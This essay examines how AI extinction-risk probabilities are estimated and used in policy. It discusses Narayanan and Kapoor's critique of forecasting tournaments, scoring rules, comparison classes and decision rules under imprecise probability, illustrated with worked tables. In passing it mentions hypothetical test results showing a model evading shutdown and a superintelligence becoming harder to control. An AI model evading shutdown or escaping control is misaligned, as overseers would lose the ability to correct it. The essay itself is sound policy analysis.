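A forecaster who can't justify a probability might still ask to be trusted because of past accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would prepare for the landing, because skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting alien landings.

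Narayanan and Kapoor also think scores can't expose forecasters who exaggerate small risks. Suppose the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One forecaster reports every probability exactly. Another does the same, but reports 1% for any event less likely than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the first forecaster would need something like a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and a trillion for the better Brier score.

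Those numbers are enormous partly because the two people are assumed to forecast different events, so luck in the events outweighs the small difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 140,000 forecasts are enough to detect the difference under the logarithmic score. Only about 1,400 of those concern events with a probability below 1%, where the two disagree. Cruder exaggeration is easier to detect. If someone answers 1% to 300 questions and none of the events happens, the evidence favors, by about 20 to 1, a rival who answered one in a million to each.

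So a long enough test would reveal the exaggeration, but the 2022 tournament had only 172 questions. A forecaster who did well on rare events in other fields might also still be wrong about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules also push estimates up. Because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes a mistaken 0%, someone who is unsure should lean towards the higher end. For example, a forecaster who thinks 0.01%, 1% and 10% are equally plausible does best by reporting the mean, 3.7%, although her middle value is 1%. But 3.7% is also the probability she should use in the decision rule, for the same reason that a government that trusts several people equally should average their estimates.

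### Costly rules and controversial beliefs

Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument would still hold if forecasts improved somewhat. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on open models, which anyone can download and run. People who would lose from such a ban could fairly ask for a justification, and citing a 3% forecast wouldn't be enough if the forecasters couldn't explain how they reached it.

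A government could give better reasons than a probability alone, such as test results that show a model evading shutdown. The freedom argument can also be made against developers. Building advanced AI exposes people to a danger they never agreed to because the developers believe it is small, and reasonable people reject that belief too. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. That seems right for rules about what a programmer may publish, where the loss of freedom is certain and the harm is remote, but it is harder to accept for rules on a company whose own staff put the risk of killing everyone above 10%.

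### Uncertainty isn't safety

One reader who replied to the essay on AI as Normal Technology asked whether uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. That claim compares the risk with restrictions to the risk without them, and if nobody can estimate either, nobody can know which is higher. Another reader pointed out that a government can't avoid such judgments by declining to state them, because whenever preparing for one future makes another worse, its choice reflects some view about which is more likely.

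A year earlier, Scott Alexander had criticized a cruder version of the argument, made by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had written that nobody can foresee the effects of so radical a technology, that extinction is one distant possibility among many, and that society should go ahead. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander summarizes this as the claim that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He replies that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching, people wouldn't conclude that there was no need to worry just because they didn't know what to expect.

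Alexander also shows how easily people can choose a comparison that gives the answer they want. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by his count, more intelligent human species replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, and the predecessors always died out, which suggests a risk near 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this example to support their point about comparison classes.

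Alexander goes too far when he adds that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. A lack of information doesn't justify either 50% or zero. Applying his rule separately to extinction from AI, from a pandemic and from nuclear war within the same decade gives probabilities that add up to 150%. They can't total more than 100%, because humanity can die out only once.

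Alexander's criticism fits Cowen better than it fits Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that governments should act on the risk and who oppose only the measures that depend on the risk being high. They largely agree with Alexander that people can give probabilities to unique events, but they don't think anyone has estimated the risk of extinction from AI well enough to justify a costly law.

### Where the orders of magnitude come from

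AI experts in one survey gave chances of extinction within five years that ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tries to explain spreads like this. One reason is that people anchor on the question's scale, as experiments with percentages and odds have shown. Another is that a probability has no natural floor. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows it is between ten thousand and about a billion, which limits the possible error, but an estimate of extinction risk can be wrong by a factor of a million.

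Good data may not help much in estimating the probability of extinction. Researchers have recorded over 13,000 terrorist attacks across 50 years, and the share of attacks that exceed a given death toll falls in a regular pattern as the toll rises. titotal extends this pattern to the whole human population and gets a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years, but advises readers not to take the figure seriously. The estimate extends the pattern seven powers of ten beyond the data. The exponent that describes the pattern also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and over that distance the difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

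Reluctance to give very low probabilities can also lead people astray. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because 1% would sound overconfident. Scientists' best estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so 5% is about 700 times too high. Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can produce the opposite error. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages of the Republican primaries, and so a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which Trump went on to win.

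Small errors also compound. Suppose an argument has six steps, and the estimate for each is independently as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. The product of the six estimates then has a 22% chance of being wrong by a factor of at least 81.

Groupthink, by contrast, makes the spread of estimates too narrow. If a well-known thinker says 5%, others may settle near 5% without an independent reason. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that this will happen to reciprocal scoring, because participants in any future tournament can start from the previous tournament's published medians.

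titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. Whether that is true depends on where the spread lies. If the risk without AI is 3%, then someone who thinks the risk with AI is 1 in 100 billion and someone who thinks it is 1 in 1,000 will make nearly the same choice. Both should accept a surviving world about 3% worse. The spread between 1% and 30% is only a factor of 30, but it matters much more, because it takes them from accepting a world 2% worse to requiring one 39% better.

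### What Narayanan and Kapoor say now

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, calls it "unviable" to use extinction-risk probabilities in a cost-benefit analysis, and adds that nobody even knows whether some policies would help or harm. It classes catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. It compares this to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question.

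In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor still listed the 2024 essay among their foundational work as of September 2026. Their newer essay, published in the weeks after Coxon's resignation, recommends supplementing alignment research with human oversight, defenses against AI attacks and recovery plans. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic ammette*, the newer essay doesn't directly address Hubinger's estimate of over 10%.

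Their tone about restrictions has softened a little since 2024, when they expected limits on AI development to increase existential risk. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, is more about the misuse of AI than its escape from control. In it, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, but they ask for a stronger justification the more a measure restricts people who haven't caused any harm. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says existential threats are among the "valid things to worry about". He expects AI's effects to take decades, which would leave more time to respond.

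### Deciding with several probabilities

A government can keep every estimate it finds credible instead of picking one forecaster's number. This approach is known as *imprecise probability*. If one option is better on all the estimates, the differences between them don't affect the choice. Suppose four forecasters have each estimated the risk of extinction over a century with and without advanced AI.

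| Forecaster | Risk if built | Risk if not built | The surviving world with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 0.5% | has to be 0.5% better |
| Ben | 10% | 3% | has to be 8% better |
| Carla | 30% | 10% | has to be 29% better |
| Dev | 0.4% | 2% | can be 1.6% worse |

Leaving Dev aside for now, the other three differ by a factor of 30 about the risk of building AI, but they all think not building it is safer. Someone who saw only the two ranges, 1–30% with AI and 0.5–10% without it, would miss this agreement because the ranges overlap. As far as she could tell, the risk might be 1% with AI and 10% without it. Those numbers would favor building even if it made the surviving world 9% worse, but none of the three believes anything like them.

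Paired answers reveal more because a person's habits, such as writing 5% for anything unlikely, tend to affect both of them. She also uses the same period and the same idea of extinction each time. The effect on the spread follows from a standard formula:

variance of the difference = variance of risk if built + variance of risk if not built − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two answers rise and fall together. For Ana, Ben and Carla, the standard deviation of the difference between the two risks is about 8 percentage points, but it would be about 13 if their two answers were unrelated.

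Pairing the questions doesn't remove every error. A forecaster may have thought carefully about AI but very little about other dangers, or may adjust her second answer to make the first look sensible. Organizers could check for such adjustments by varying the order of the questions. Both questions also have to ask what would happen if a choice were imposed, since learning that somebody made that choice is a different condition.

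Adding Dev's estimates barely changes the ranges, which become 0.4–30% and 0.5–10%, but he disagrees with the others about safety because he expects advanced AI to remove more danger than it adds. Even without Dev, people who agree about safety can disagree about whether to build it. If AI made the surviving world 5% better, Ana would build it, but Ben and Carla wouldn't.

When the forecasters disagree, the government needs a further rule. Suppose that AI would make the surviving world 20% better. The next table gives the expected value of each option, on a scale where extinction is 0 and certain survival without AI is 100. It adds a third option, which is to delay building AI for safety research. Delay cuts the extinction risk to 0.8% in Ana's estimate, 5% in Ben's and 14% in Carla's, but Dev, who worries about other dangers during the wait, thinks it raises the risk to 0.8%. The surviving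 world is also only 15% better under this option, because the benefits come later.

| | Build now | Never build | Delay, then build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 118.8 | 99.5 | 114.1 |
| Ben | 108.0 | 97.0 | 109.3 |
| Carla | 84.0 | 90.0 | 98.9 |
| Dev | 119.5 | 98.0 | 114.1 |
| Lowest value | 84.0 | 90.0 | 98.9 |
| Largest regret | 14.9 | 21.5 | 5.4 |
| Average | 107.6 | 96.1 | 109.1 |

With only the first two options available, a government that guards against the worst case never builds, because the lowest value is 84 for building and 90 for never building. A government that minimizes regret, the most it could lose by choosing wrongly, builds, because it would lose 6 points by building if Carla is right but 21.5 by never building if Dev is right. A government that trusts all four equally compares the averages and also builds.

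The worst-case rule uses only the most pessimistic forecast for each option, so its result can depend heavily on whose forecasts are included. It doesn't always favor caution about AI. If a fifth person put the risk at 1% with AI and 50% without it, never building would have the lowest value, 50, and the rule would favor building. Minimizing regret is odd in that adding an option can change how the existing ones compare. The largest regret from building now is 6 when delay isn't an option and 14.9 when it is.

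The delay does well across the range in the sense that it ranks first under all three rules, even though Ana and Dev would both rather build now. This result depends on the delay working. If waiting left Carla's risk above 22%, for example because the pause ended in a race, never building would again have the best worst case.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of robustness. Their "no regret" policies include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and requirements to report accidents, which would help whether or not superintelligence is close. The unnamed reader who raised the problem of uncertainty agreed but added that policies should also do enough good if the risk is high. If such measures cut every forecaster's risk from building by a tenth without any drawbacks, all four would welcome them. But Carla's risk would still be 27%, and she would still prefer never building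 to building now.

Some choices have no answer that works well in every scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that spreading open models could strengthen society's defenses if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control if it isn't. Governments can still prepare to change policy later. *Radical Optionality* argues for building now the institutions that governments would need in many different futures, and warns that uncertainty makes it tempting to delay.

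### Words instead of numbers

Public statements about the danger often give no percentage. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which many researchers and company heads signed, calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but doesn't say how large that risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the statement but prefer its bluntness to what they call a charade of quantification. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as Axios summarizes it, said that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. That finding is useful for deciding whether to keep using current models, but it doesn't cover the future systems at issue.

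Dario Amodei told CNN in September 2026 that he used to give "unconditional probabilities" because they were an easy way to express some chance of things going wrong, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* He now thinks a single figure makes the outcome sound like a roll of the dice. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports him saying that if the industry and governments take the right paths, the chance of something going wrong is very low, but if they take the wrong one, it could be even higher than the estimates he was asked about. He added that going too slowly is also dangerous, because the wrong people could end up in charge of the technology.

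This at least gives each path its own risk, but "very low" could mean 0.1% or 5%. If the risk without AI is 3%, a 0.1% risk from building it would be worth taking even if AI made the surviving world 2.9% worse, while a 5% risk would be worth taking only if AI made that world at least 2.1% better. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer used the answers of 23 NATO officers to show that people attach widely different numbers to such phrases. Two ministers could therefore both call the risk "very low" without noticing that they disagree about whether to take it.

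Stating a risk as a number doesn't guarantee that policymakers will understand it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people about a thousand times less worried. They describe policymakers turning experts' precise figures back into the vague fears that the experts started with. People can also trust a number without checking its basis. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticises the press for repeating Hubinger's "greater than 10 per cent" with very little inquiry into where it came from.

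Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to publish the evidence and process behind each figure, so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough. If forecasters did this for each policy separately, readers could also see what the forecasters disagreed about, which they can't learn from an estimate such as "10%" or "very low".
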